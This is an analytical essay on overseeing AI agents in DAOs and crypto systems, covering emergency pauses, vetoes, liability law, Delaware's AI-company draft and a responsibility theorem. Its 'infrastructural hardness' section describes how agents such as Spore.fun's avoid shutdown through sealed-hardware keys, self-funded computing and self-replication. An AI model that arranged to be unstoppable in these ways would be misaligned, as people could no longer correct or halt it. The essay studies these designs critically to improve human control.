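Voters can shorten the delay before their decisions take effect, even though that delay restrains them. In February 2025, Sky's *Out-of-Schedule Executive Vote* (2025) cut it from 30 hours to 18. The same package let holders of the governance token MKR borrow $100 against $125 of collateral, down from $200. Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate* raised the question of whether the aim was to secure Sky or to consolidate control. By April 2026 the delay was 24 hours, and Sky's *Atlas Edit Weekly Cycle Proposal* (2026) proposed raising it to 48.

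Lido, a service that locks up ether for its users, gives those users a veto. Holders of its governance token, LDO, vote on the rules, but the ether belongs to holders of another token, stETH. Lido's *Governance Stack* explains that a proposal affecting stETH holders waits at least three days, plus another 24 hours before anyone can execute it. If holders of more than 1% of stETH oppose the proposal, the wait grows to between 5 and 45 days. If holders of more than 10% oppose it, Lido carries out no proposals until those opponents have withdrawn from the service.

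This protects people who have money at stake but no governance tokens, a group that most DAOs leave out. But after such a withdrawal, their ether stays locked for another 60 to 180 days, according to Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance*. A large holder could also use the veto to delay a necessary repair. Lido limits this with a cooldown period after each veto, when pending proposals can go ahead even if opposition is still above 1%.

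At Lido, an authorized committee handles routine business by filing a motion, which passes after 72 hours unless holders of 0.5% of all LDO object. This saves voters a lot of work, but an agent with the power to file motions could submit 50 a week, and few people would keep reading them.

### Emergency pauses

Because a vote can take many days, Lido also lets committees pause parts of its system immediately. Under the rules described in Lido's *CircuitBreaker*, a committee can pause only the contracts that members have assigned to it, and each contract only once before members have to reappoint the committee. It can't restart the contracts or access any money. The initial setting ends each pause after 21 days, which allows about ten days for two votes, four for the veto timelock and seven for analysis.

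Each committee also has to send a signal, initially at least once a year, or it loses its power to pause. If a Lido committee misses its signal, the system keeps running without that safeguard, whereas a missed monthly confirmation, as suggested for the translation DAO, would stop the payments. The expiry prevents someone who finds an abandoned key from using it years later, but members could discover during an emergency that nobody can pause the contract.

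Aave's emergency group can pause a market with four signatures out of seven, while an ordinary proposal needs at least 320,000 votes. Since a change of signers in May 2026, the group has kept the signers' identities secret to make them harder to attack. Aave's members therefore can't check whether four signers work for the same company, or whether one bet on a fall in a token's price before halting its market. A separate contract has a more limited emergency power. It can freeze new deposits and loans in a market, but people can still repay and withdraw, and only a vote can lift the freeze.

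Arbitrum's Security Council used a much broader power in April 2026. On April 18, thieves took about $292 million from KelpDAO, another crypto project. Late on April 20, the council froze 30,766 ETH linked to the theft, worth about $71 million, as The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reported. The council briefly replaced a contract, moved the ETH without the holder's signature and then restored the original contract, according to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). Only a further governance decision can release the funds.

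The council acted with information from law enforcement, but the freeze still set off an argument about decentralization, according to ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026). A council that can take a thief's money this way can also take an innocent person's, by mistake or on purpose. The council didn't have to wait for a vote, but it still acted two days after the theft and froze only about a quarter of the stolen money.

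Snowbridge's *RFC-0166* (2026) proposes letting anyone who puts down a deposit halt the bridge, which connects Polkadot to Ethereum, without relying on a committee. The Fellowship, a body of Polkadot experts, would resolve the matter afterward. The size of the deposit is difficult to set because $5,000 wouldn't deter a competitor who could gain $50,000 from an hour's halt, but $100,000 might stop an honest programmer from reporting an attack.

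### Permissions, disputes and compensation

Members can also withdraw an agent's permissions. This normally takes a vote, but some systems, such as Sky's rate module, have a faster way to do it. Withdrawing permissions stops further actions but does not reverse earlier ones. A majority could also abuse this power by removing a risk manager whose warnings were inconvenient.

A dispute procedure can reverse an action if the money stays locked while judges hear both sides. Arbitrum's freeze locks the stolen ether so that voters can decide where it goes before anyone spends it. Hearings usually take days or weeks, so they are too slow to stop an agent that is still causing damage. People can also use them to tie up a rival's money with a false claim, unless claimants have to put down a deposit.

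If the money can't be recovered, the only remedy is compensation. After Aave's wrongful liquidations, nobody could force the traders to return the collateral, so the plan was for the DAO's treasury to cover most of the loss. Members who vote on compensation are spending their own money, and may pay too little to outsiders or too much to friends. Setting rules for claims and creating a reserve in advance reduces both temptations.

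### An agent's speed and a voter's

The liquidations also show how much faster a program can act than people can respond. Rekt reports that Aave's contract carried out the program's faulty recommendation one block after receiving it, and Ethereum adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds. The table compares this with what people did that day and how long a new vote takes under the settings in TokenLogic's framework.

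| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| The contract carries out the program's recommendation | About 12 seconds |
| Traders complete 47 liquidations | About 2 minutes |
| Chaos Labs pauses the program | Up to 1 hour 27 minutes |
| Chaos Labs and BGD Labs correct the price | 4 hours 8 minutes |
| A vote takes effect by the fast route | 5 days |
| A vote takes effect by the standard route | 13 days |

The fast route takes five days, with a one-day wait, a three-day vote and a one-day timelock. The standard route adds four days of discussion and a four-day preliminary vote. Even if every token holder had wanted to undo the update at 11:47 that morning, the fast route would have taken 3,600 times as long as the liquidations. Aave's most sensitive changes would have taken even longer because they have a seven-day timelock.

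A veto period wouldn't have helped either, because it delays proposals. The program didn't need a new proposal, since members had already approved its power to make updates. To give people a chance to stop a single update, the contract would have to delay the update itself for longer than they need to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out.

LlamaRisk later proposed an hours-long delay before updates take effect. On March 10, this would have helped only if someone had tested the update during the delay, because there would not yet have been any liquidations to show that something was wrong.

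Some actions can't wait that long. For those, members can estimate the most they could lose before anyone intervenes:

largest loss = spending limit per hour × hours needed to stop the agent

An agent that can spend $1,000 an hour could lose $120,000 during a five-day vote on whether to stop it. A committee that can stop it within two hours would limit the loss to $2,000. This is a strong reason to accept a committee, even though it concentrates power, as long as it can only pause the agent and members can replace the committee's signers.

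### Infrastructural hardness

All these interventions require someone to have kept access to the system. Hu and Rong use the term "infrastructural hardness" for how strongly the technology an agent runs on resists intervention, shutdown or collapse.

Suppose the translation DAO's agent runs on a server that Ines rents, under code she can edit, and pays grants from a wallet she controls. She can switch off the server, move the money or change the code. She would lose these powers one at a time as the agent's parts left her control:

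- *Execution:* If many independent operators can run the agent, switching off one machine doesn't end it.
- *Keys:* If only the agent has the key to its wallet, in sealed hardware that even the machine's owner can't open, Ines can't move the money.
- *Funds:* If the agent earns enough to pay for its own computing, members can't stop it by cutting its budget.
- *Code:* If nobody can change the program, nobody can correct it.

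Hu and Rong also list two other factors, whether changes to the system need wide agreement and how far past choices limit later ones. They give no way to measure hardness or weigh one factor against another, so the scale can rank clear cases but not close ones.

Truth Terminal was the weakest of the three examples. The AI researcher Andy Ayrey created it as performance art, and its posts on X led the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Supporters then launched a related token that was briefly worth $1 billion. The agent's influence depended on an account that X could close, and its Bitcoin was a gift rather than a steady income.

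Freysa's decision about its prize was harder to override, which places Freysa near the hard end of the scale for that type of decision. Its other decisions were much easier to override.

Of the agents covered here, Spore.fun's are the hardest to stop. They keep their keys in sealed hardware on a network of independently owned machines. They issue their own tokens, pay for their own computing and can create new agents, and have produced five generations. Hu and Rong write that even the developers can't shut an agent down or reach its keys, but they base this on the design and describe no serious attempt to stop one. An agent may run out of money for computing if people stop buying its tokens, although no single person can make that happen on demand.

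In a later paper, *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) argue that partial decentralization at several layers can produce a system that no single intervention can stop. This is in tension with their earlier remark that an agent remains vulnerable to a failure at any layer. An agent that needs a model, a machine and money should stop when it loses any one of them. The later claim holds only if the agent, or someone who wants it to survive, can replace whatever it loses. How quickly the agent could find a new host therefore matters more than how many of its layers are decentralized.

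### When there is nobody to order

Most rules for AI work by giving someone an order. An authority tells a person or company what to do, checks whether they did it and imposes a penalty if they didn't. Even a law that requires safe design gives an order to a designer. Hu and Rong call this "normative address" and identify four things it presupposes:

- *Identifiability:* There is someone to address. A person who launches an agent anonymously may be impossible to find.
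- *Detectability:* The authority can see whether anyone broke the rule. Sealed hardware can hide what an agent is doing.
- *Jurisdiction:* The authority has power over the person it addresses. When China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, miners moved abroad.
- *Responsiveness:* The person can understand the order and obey it, and their obedience changes what the system does.

A system has an accountability gap when no one can identify the person responsible for it. It has an incapacitation gap when that person is known but nothing changes even if they obey an order to stop it. A system can have one gap without the other. For example, if an anonymous person runs an agent on an ordinary rented server, there is an accountability gap, but the server company can still switch the agent off.

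Tornado Cash, which involved no AI, had the opposite problem. Its smart contracts on Ethereum pool people's cryptocurrency and pay it out again, which makes it hard to trace who paid whom. In 2024, a Dutch court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the contracts kept running. In April 2026, an investigator quoted in BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH* wrote that the addresses used in the KelpDAO theft had received their money from Tornado Cash.

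Some scholars want to give AI systems their own companies, which would give people someone to sue. But Hu and Rong point out that a judgment against the company's owners might not stop the agent.

### Reaching the hosts and exchanges

An authority that can't reach an agent may still be able to reach the businesses around it. Hu and Rong cite research by Cristodaro and colleagues, who found that sanctions on Tornado Cash sharply reduced the money passing through it because intermediaries complied. The code was unaffected, but far fewer people used it. If the aim was to reduce money laundering, the sanctions achieved much of that.

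An AI agent may be easier to pressure than Tornado Cash. Ethereum runs a smart contract whenever a user pays the fee, so the contract needs no income. An agent has to keep paying for a machine to run its model. It may also need an exchange that lists its token and a website where people can find it. Arbitrum's freeze shows that people can sometimes intervene in the underlying blockchain too.

But intermediaries can't be relied on to stop an agent in an emergency. The owner of a machine with sealed hardware may not know which agent is running on it, so the only sure way to remove one is to stop running sealed work for everyone, including honest customers. A host in another country may ignore an order to shut an agent down. An exchange can refuse to trade an agent's tokens, but it can't reverse a payment the agent has already made.

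The objection therefore refutes the strongest version of Hu and Rong's argument, that ordinary law can't constrain such agents. It doesn't refute a weaker version, that pressure on intermediaries can leave an agent with less money and make it less useful, but often can't stop a particular action in time.

### Rules built into protocols

Hu and Rong conclude that rules for these agents have to be part of the protocols the agents use. They compare such a rule to a highway median barrier, which works whether or not the driver knows the traffic laws. A protocol can block a forbidden transaction without anyone having to find the agent's owner.

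Hu and Rong give two draft Ethereum standards as early examples. One, ERC-8004, would create registries of agents' identities, reputations and checked work. They present it as a response to the accountability gap, because an unregistered agent couldn't build a reputation or be found through the registry. But they also say that it works without identifying a human, so a victim could learn which agent caused the harm and still have nobody to question. The standard would usefully make agents easier to tell apart, but it wouldn't close the gap.

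ERC-8183 would hold the payment for a job until an evaluator confirmed the work, which could prevent a bad payment if the evaluator was honest. The standard wouldn't switch the agent off or affect what it did outside the job. Both standards cover only agents that use them, and Hu and Rong concede that agents could move to a more permissive blockchain.

The developers of a blockchain might want every agent that holds money to accept a freeze from a nine-member council. The people who write such rules would have a lot of power, so Hu and Rong set four conditions.

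*Legitimacy* concerns who authorized the rule. A vote of token holders would give it weak authority, because the vote would exclude most of the people an agent could hurt. *Contestability* means that people can challenge and change the rule, for example through an upgrade process or an expiry date. This conflicts with making the rule tamper-proof, since an agent's wealthy backers could use the same process to repeal it.

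*Transparency* requires both published code and an explanation that ordinary people can read. Aave's emergency group would meet this standard for its powers but not for its membership, which is secret. *Non-domination* means nobody can use control of the protocol to exercise arbitrary power over others. A council with Lido's single-use pause would come much closer to this than one that could rewrite contracts and move money, as Arbitrum's council did.

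The conditions work well for identifying bad rules, but they don't specify how much legitimacy or transparency is enough. Hu and Rong themselves say no existing proposal fully resolves the problem.

Hu and Rong's conclusion also depends more on ordinary law than it first appears, because someone has to persuade or compel hardware makers and blockchain developers to adopt the rules. They accept this, and argue that a small number of identifiable builders is easier to deal with than countless anonymous owners. That is plausible, but it means protocol rules and pressure on intermediaries work best together, since a built-in limit can block a payment within seconds and a court can deal with harms that no programmer foresaw. The limit also has to exist before the agent starts, or the infrastructure has to allow someone to add it later.

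### The six questions for non-overridable agents

When an agent makes a payment from its own funds, the people at risk include anyone it trades with, holders of its token, and outsiders affected by what it buys.

| Question | Maker known | Maker unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable party | Partly: a forum can question the maker about releasing it, but the maker may not accept responsibility for later decisions | No |
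| Mandate | Partly: only if someone authorized the task and the code contains specific limits | No: code may limit the agent, but nobody can show who authorized it |
| Record | Partly: the ledger shows the payment, but sealed hardware can hide the reasons | Partly: the same |
| Explanation | Partly: the maker can explain the design, if a forum can compel an answer | No |
| Override | No: hosts and exchanges may weaken it, but no single party can stop it in time | No |
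| Remedy | Partly: the maker may be able to pay, but can't draw on the agent's funds | No, unless the code set money aside for victims |

An agent whose maker is unknown has both gaps, and no DAO should give such an agent a job in which it could seriously hurt anyone. Knowing who made an agent improves several answers, but it doesn't help anyone override the agent, so the precautions have to come before release.

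A DAO could still use such an agent for something small. If it gave the agent $2,000 and no way to get more, and a contract ended all payments after 90 days, members could lose at most $2,000. That limit would not protect people outside the DAO. With a social media account, the agent could publish a false accusation that ends a translator's career, so the DAO would also have to restrict it to actions that can do little harm to outsiders.

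## Who is legally responsible

Hosts and exchanges can weaken an agent, but anyone it harms usually wants compensation and needs someone a court can order to pay. Many DAOs have no company behind them, and US courts have started to work out who owes the money in such cases. A few states have created legal forms for DAOs, and Delaware is considering one for AI-managed businesses.

### A DAO with no legal form

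People who run a business together for profit can form a general partnership without signing anything or meaning to. Each partner is then personally liable for all of the partnership's debts. A DAO that earns money for its token holders may be such a partnership. One that seeks no profit is more likely to be an unincorporated association, and its members' liability varies by state.

Ooki DAO ran a platform for trading with borrowed money. Its founders first ran the platform through an ordinary company, then handed control to token holders in 2021. In September 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator, sued the DAO for offering such trades without registering. The DAO had no address for court papers, so the CFTC submitted them through the help-chat box on the DAO's website and posted them on the DAO's forum. Judge William Orrick accepted this way of delivering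 the papers and held that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 he ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

This is a weak precedent because nobody argued the other side. The judgment was also against the DAO itself, and it didn't order individual voters to pay. The founders had settled separately for $250,000. In that settlement, the CFTC counted token holders who had voted as members of the DAO. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because defining membership this way could discourage people from voting.

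Private lawsuits have gone further toward holding individual members liable. In March 2023, another California judge let people who had lost money in a theft from Ooki's predecessor, bZx DAO, pursue a negligence claim on the theory that its token holders were general partners. In November 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled similarly in a case against Lido DAO. A man who had lost money on Lido's governance token, LDO, argued that Lido should have registered it as a security. The judge found that he had plausibly described a general partnership that included three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly. The judge dismissed the claim against a fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because the complaint described too little involvement in running Lido.

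Both rulings came before any trial. They allowed the claims to continue but did not decide whether anyone was a partner or owed money. They still matter to a DAO that uses AI delegates. If liability depends on taking part, members might not avoid it by letting an agent vote for them. A court could easily treat the agent's vote as the member's own, since the member chose the agent and could take the vote back.

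### What registration changes

Several states recognize businesses governed through blockchain software, as Quinn notes in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). Under a 2021 Wyoming law, a DAO can register as a limited liability company (LLC). The company is then liable for its own debts, and members normally risk only what they put in. It must also have a registered agent, a person or firm in the state that accepts court papers. Smart contracts may manage the company, but only if someone can update them.

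Since July 2024, Wyoming has also offered the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA), which needs at least 100 members with a common nonprofit purpose. A DUNA can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. It can earn money and pay members for their work, but it can't distribute profits as dividends. Uniswap's token holders voted to adopt this form in 2025.

The translation DAO could become a DUNA if it had enough members. Someone like Tomás could then sue the association, and a member who had only voted for the grants program would not owe him anything. Ines could still be liable for her own carelessness, because neither form protects people from liability for their own actions.

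### From the agent's act to a person

The word "agent" is misleading here. In American common law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, and a computer program is only a tool. A contract made by a business's software can still bind the business, even if no employee looked at it.

A Canadian tribunal applied similar reasoning to a chatbot in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

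Up to four parties may be involved when a DAO's agent causes harm. The developer builds the agent, the operator runs it, the deployer decides to use it for a task, and the voters approve that decision. In the translation DAO, the developer would be the software supplier, the operator would be Ines, the deployer would be the DAO, and the voters would be its members. A victim could try four main legal routes.

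| Doctrine | What the victim has to show | Whom it could reach | Main difficulty for a DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Someone acted through the software, or an employee caused harm at work | Deployer, or the operator's employer | An unregistered DAO may have no clear employer |
| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Developer, operator or deployer; voters in rare cases | Many courts restrict claims for purely financial loss |
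| Product liability | A defective product caused the harm | Developer or seller | It usually covers injury or damaged property, and US courts disagree on whether software is a product |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity was abnormally dangerous, even with care | Whoever carried it out | The rule is meant for activities like blasting, not ordinary software |

Most of the harm a DAO's agent can do is financial, which weakens the last three routes. The borrowers in Aave's wrongful liquidations lost only money, and their compensation depended on voluntary payments. New EU rules on defective products expressly cover software sold from December 9, 2026, but they too exclude purely financial losses.

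Voters are difficult to hold liable for negligence. A member with 0.1% of the tokens who approved a spending limit probably did nothing careless, unless the danger was obvious. Under partnership law, the same member can be liable without being at fault. For ordinary members, the DAO's legal form therefore matters more than which of the four doctrines a victim sues under.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

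Delaware's proposal would put an AI in charge of a company that still has a human or corporate owner. After state legislators passed a resolution on AI agents in corporate governance, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) formed a subcommittee to design a trial. The resulting draft bill, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated June 2, 2026, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC.

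An AI agent would be the company's manager and could run it without routine human supervision. The company could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, provided its written statement of purpose covered it. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. The agent would have to keep a signed record of every action.

Each company would have a single owner, called the member. The owner could replace or retrain the AI agent, change the company's purpose, or dissolve the company. If the agent stopped working, the owner would have to appoint a replacement within 30 days and run the business until it took over. The owner could designate a person to act on its behalf, and a registered agent in Delaware would keep that person's contact details.

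A DAO could own an AIC directly only if it was already a Delaware company of the right kind. Wyoming's LLCs and DUNAs would not qualify. Neither would individuals during the trial, because only organizations formed in Delaware could apply.

**Capital and insurance.** The owner would have to put in enough cash to meet a minimum set by the Secretary of State, and add more when needed. The draft doesn't specify the minimum. The company's assets would also have to exceed its liabilities by at least that minimum. Insurance would be optional.

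The company would be responsible for its own debts. Its owner would be protected from claims that the company was merely the owner's instrument, provided the company had adequate capital when the harm occurred. The protection would not cover an owner that used the company for fraud or willful lawbreaking, or that allowed business it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose.

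Before dealing with a customer or supplier, the company would have to identify its owner, explain the limits on liability, and give the trial's end date and contact details for complaints. It would also have to make clear that Delaware did not endorse the product.

**The trial.** The program would run for 30 months, and each test could last up to 24 months. A committee of ten voting members and four non-voting legislators would approve applicants and could exempt them from some state rules if the responsible agency agreed. It could not exempt them from criminal or consumer protection law. The companies could deal only with other organizations. This restriction would keep consumers out of the trial but would not prevent harm to bystanders. Applicants would have to swear that they could shut down their agent, and the Secretary of State could suspend a test immediately.

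One provision would make it easier to hold the company liable for what its agent did. Courts would presume that the agent intended its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, and that it knew any fact it could derive from its training, so a victim wouldn't have to prove what happened inside the model. This would remove part of the problem Matthias described, at least for claims against the company.

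The rules on the owner's duties are less convincing. The owner would owe the company loyalty and care, but only the owner could sue in the company's name, so an owner who looted the company would normally have to sue itself. Creditors would have a separate right to enforce the duty to contribute capital, but that duty is unclear. If a $1 million judgment left the company insolvent, one part of the draft would seem to make the owner put in more money, while another protects the owner from paying the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which part applied, and therefore how much protection owners had.

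### Comer's objection and the state's case

Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, chief executive of the legal software company Norm Ai, argued in a Fortune commentary (2026) that a legal entity would give victims a "defined target" for damages and make an agent's conduct traceable.

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, feared that Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies would protect owners and investors. On October 26, 2026, he wrote to Governor Matt Meyer asking for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). He warned that his inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The governor's office replied only that it was reviewing the letter.

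Patibanda-Sanchez had already answered a similar criticism in July. "We're not trying to shield liability," she said in WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, adding that the aim was to define where liability falls. The draft identifies a company that owes the money, but it also shields others by limiting when they owe it. TechSpot reported that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considered the protection too generous and its justification underdeveloped. Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that Delaware had no overall plan for dealing with the harm such companies might cause.

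Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, replied that the state would be irresponsible to ignore the subject because so many businesses register there. That is a good reason to study AI-run companies, but it doesn't justify this liability rule.

Delaware also has its own interests in the plan. Corporate taxes and fees provide about a third of the state's revenue, and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that approves the tests and appoint two of its other members. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* reports that she wrote the public case for the plan with the founder of the firm building it. Her department declined to tell WHYY whether the state was paying Norm Ai.

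The public would see little of the trial's evidence. The companies would have to keep records for two years after a test and show them to the state on request, but records submitted to regulators would be exempt from public disclosure. The committee would publish a final report, and nobody could appeal its decisions on applicants. According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the bill as of November 19, 2026. Lawmakers could take it up when they return in January 2027.

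### Someone to sue

Legal scholars have proposed an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, that resembles Delaware's proposal. Humans would own it and AIs would run it, and it could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Delaware's draft mainly addresses liability and supervision during a trial, whereas the A-corp addresses two problems of identity.

The first problem is finding the human behind an agent, which the scholars call "thin" identity. Linking each A-corp to an owner would solve this if the ownership records were accurate. The second problem, "thick" identity, is working out which agent did something. A program can run as a thousand copies at once, switch models or share its memory with other programs, so a court may not know what counts as one agent. The scholars expect A-corps to solve this problem themselves, because an AI that controls a company's money would have a reason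 to share access only with AIs that pursue the same goals. The company would then come to act as a single unit.

This is a clever way to avoid defining an individual AI, but it assumes that the AIs can recognize which others share their goals and keep the rest out. An agent misled by a planted message might grant access to a program with different goals. The scholars argue for the idea but did not test it with real A-corps.

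The strongest argument for both proposals is that suing a registered company is much easier than finding an anonymous developer. A court can seize the company's money, and the owner has a reason to supervise the agent if bad conduct would destroy the owner's investment. That incentive weakens when the agent could cause harm much larger than the investment. An owner who has invested $20,000 and can lose no more than that has little financial reason to spend $50,000 to prevent the agent from causing $500,000 of harm.

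A minimum capital requirement helps only if it is proportionate to the danger the company poses. A fixed minimum could be too high for a company that writes summaries and far too low for one that trades. Mandatory insurance would protect victims better, and insurers would have their own reason to demand testing. But insurers need data on past losses to calculate premiums, and little exists for AI-managed companies.

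Control is a separate problem, because a judgment doesn't stop an agent that its owner can't switch off. This is the incapacitation gap applied to companies. Delaware's trial would reduce this risk by requiring applicants to swear that they can terminate the agent. That requirement is in the temporary trial rules, not the rules for the companies themselves, so lawmakers would need to carry it over if they later dropped the trial and made the companies permanent.

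### Duties before anything goes wrong

Liability law mostly deals with harm that has already happened. Singapore and the European Union also have rules and guidance on what organizations should do before they let an AI system act.

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and doesn't replace an organization's existing legal duties. It recommends that organizations assess an agent's risks and limit its powers before using it, make specific people accountable for it, build in technical controls, and give users the information and training they need to use it responsibly. It also recommends requiring a person's approval at important points, such as before an irreversible payment.

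A DAO can do some of this unusually well, because a smart contract can enforce a spending limit more firmly than an office policy can. Assigning accountability is harder, because the framework assumes an organization with managers who can divide up the work, and an unregistered DAO may have only a forum and a list of addresses. Appointing someone like Ines would do much to solve this problem.

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. An organization that deploys a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. An organization that finds a serious problem must report it and may have to stop using the system.

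The Act took effect in stages from February 2025, when its bans on certain uses began to apply. The duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Anyone planning such a system should check the amended timetable.

Whether a DAO's agent counts as high-risk under the Act depends on its task. A program that sets interest rates for everyone on a lending service doesn't score individual people, so it probably falls outside the credit category. If the translation DAO's grants agent chose which freelance translators got paid work, a regulator might decide that it fell under the employment category, which includes access to self-employment.

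The Act defines a deployer broadly enough to include a "body" that uses AI under its authority, so a DAO wouldn't necessarily be exempt just because it has no company. But a regulator may not know whom to contact, since the token holders may live in many countries and the one person who runs the server may say that the DAO made all the decisions. The Act also has no general scheme for compensating victims, so someone harmed by a breach would usually still need a claim under a country's ordinary liability law.

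### One false report under three legal forms

Suppose a DAO with 300 members sells originality checks to publishers and shares the profits among its token holders. An AI agent compares translations and sends the reports. Priya, who runs the agent, has turned off human review to save time. The agent confuses two firms with similar names and tells a publisher that Northgate, a small translation firm, copied a rival's work. Northgate loses the publisher's business, and a court awards it $120,000, but the DAO has only $70,000.

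If the DAO has no legal form, a court may treat it as a general partnership, since it runs a business for profit. Northgate would normally have to collect the $70,000 first. It could then pursue any member it could find for the other $50,000, even one who held 1% of the tokens and had never heard of Northgate. That member could try to make the other 299 pay their shares, but most of them might be anonymous.

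If the DAO had registered as a Wyoming LLC, the company would owe the money. Northgate would get $70,000, and the members would not owe anything merely because they were members.

In the third version, the DAO has organized as a Delaware LLC and joined the AIC trial. The LLC puts $25,000 into an AIC and keeps $45,000. The publisher received all the required disclosures, but Northgate didn't, because it wasn't a customer or supplier. Northgate would benefit from the presumption that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its report. The exceptions to the owner's protection probably wouldn't help Northgate, since writing such reports was the company's stated purpose and nobody committed fraud.

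Northgate would therefore argue that $25,000 was too little capital for this business, or that the owner had to add money after the judgment. If it won either argument, it could reach the LLC's $45,000 as well.

| Legal form | Who owes the $120,000 | What Northgate collects | What remains unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, treated as a partnership | The DAO and every partner | $120,000, if it finds a member who can pay the last $50,000 | Nothing |
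| Wyoming LLC | The LLC | $70,000 | $50,000 |
| Delaware AIC owned by an LLC | The AIC, and perhaps its owner | $25,000, or $70,000 if it can reach the owner's money | $95,000 or $50,000 |

Northgate could also sue Priya under all three forms for turning off the review, and the amounts leave out anything it could win from her. The partnership is best for Northgate and worst for the members, who could lose their savings over a decision they never saw. Registration protects them by moving part of the loss to Northgate. Liability insurance that paid $100,000 for such a claim would have covered the shortfall in every version, but neither Wyoming's LLC law nor the Delaware draft requires a DAO to buy it.

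## Can responsibility always be assigned? A formal argument

A court can order a DAO to pay Northgate without deciding how much of the blame belongs to Priya, to the agent's developer or to the voters. Dividing the blame may be harder, and Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) argue in *The Accountability Horizon* that it is sometimes impossible. Their theorem, published in April, states that once AI agents in a feedback loop with people become autonomous enough, no division of responsibility among individuals can satisfy four basic conditions. They compare it to Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting system can meet a short list of fairness conditions, but one step of their argument fails.

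### Two kinds of autonomy and a loop

*Epistemic autonomy* measures how far an agent's beliefs are independent of its supervisor's:

epistemic autonomy = 1 − I ÷ H

Here *H* is the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs, and *I* is how much knowing the supervisor's beliefs reduces that uncertainty. The result is 0 if the supervisor's beliefs fully determine the agent's and 1 if they reveal nothing about the agent's.

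*Executive autonomy* is the probability that the agent does something its supervisor would not approve. The translation DAO's agent could pay 100 grants without asking Ines and still have zero executive autonomy, if she would have approved every one. The proof also treats this number as the share of actions that come from the agent's own policy rather than a human-aligned one. The two measures differ whenever the agent's own policy leads it to an action the supervisor would have approved.

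Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply the two numbers to get *compound autonomy*, the share of an agent's behavior that is both its own and based on beliefs other participants can't see. They also define autonomy in goals and in contacts with other agents, but neither affects the theorem.

In a feedback loop, each participant influences the next and the last influences the first. The theorem concerns "mixed" loops, which contain at least one human and one AI agent.

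Suppose the lending DAO employs a risk officer, Marta, and two agents. The first agent sets the borrowing rate. The second sees the rate and decides how to split the DAO's cash between investments and a reserve. Marta reads the reserve report and adjusts the first agent's instructions, which changes the rate. After several rounds, the three settle on a high rate and a reserve below the minimum that members wanted, although each response looked sensible when it was made. Assume for now that nobody else could have affected the reserve.

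### The four axioms

Each participant *i* gets a share ρᵢ, between 0 and 1, of the responsibility for the low reserve. CEᵢ is the effect of that participant's action on the probability of the outcome. κᵢ is the probability the participant could have assigned to the outcome in advance, knowing their own action and whatever else they had seen.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Only someone whose action affected the outcome can bear responsibility for it | If ρᵢ > 0, then CEᵢ > 0 |
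| Foreseeability bound | Nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome | ρᵢ ≤ κᵢ |
| Non-vacuity | At least one participant bears more than a trivial share | ρᵢ ≥ τ for some *i* |
| Completeness | The shares add up to the whole | Σ ρᵢ = 1 |

The symbol τ stands for a minimum share above zero that the organization chooses. If Marta could foresee a 25% chance of a low reserve, she can bear at most 25% of the responsibility under the foreseeability bound.

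### Deriving the threshold

Attributability rules out everyone outside the loop, since only the three participants affected the reserve.

In their next lemma, Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that no participant can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, where Λ is the lowest compound autonomy among the loop's AI agents. Predicting the outcome requires predicting what the agents will do, and at least a share Λ of each agent's behavior is hidden from the other participants. Even an agent that knows its own plans can't foresee how another agent will respond to them.

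By the foreseeability bound, no participant's share can exceed 1 − Λ either. In a loop of *n* participants, the shares therefore add up to at most

n × (1 − Λ)

Completeness requires a total of 1, which is possible only if n × (1 − Λ) is at least 1. Rearranged, this gives

Λ ≤ 1 − 1/n

The right-hand side is the "accountability horizon". For a system with several mixed loops, *n* is the size of the smallest. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.667 for three and 0.9 for ten.

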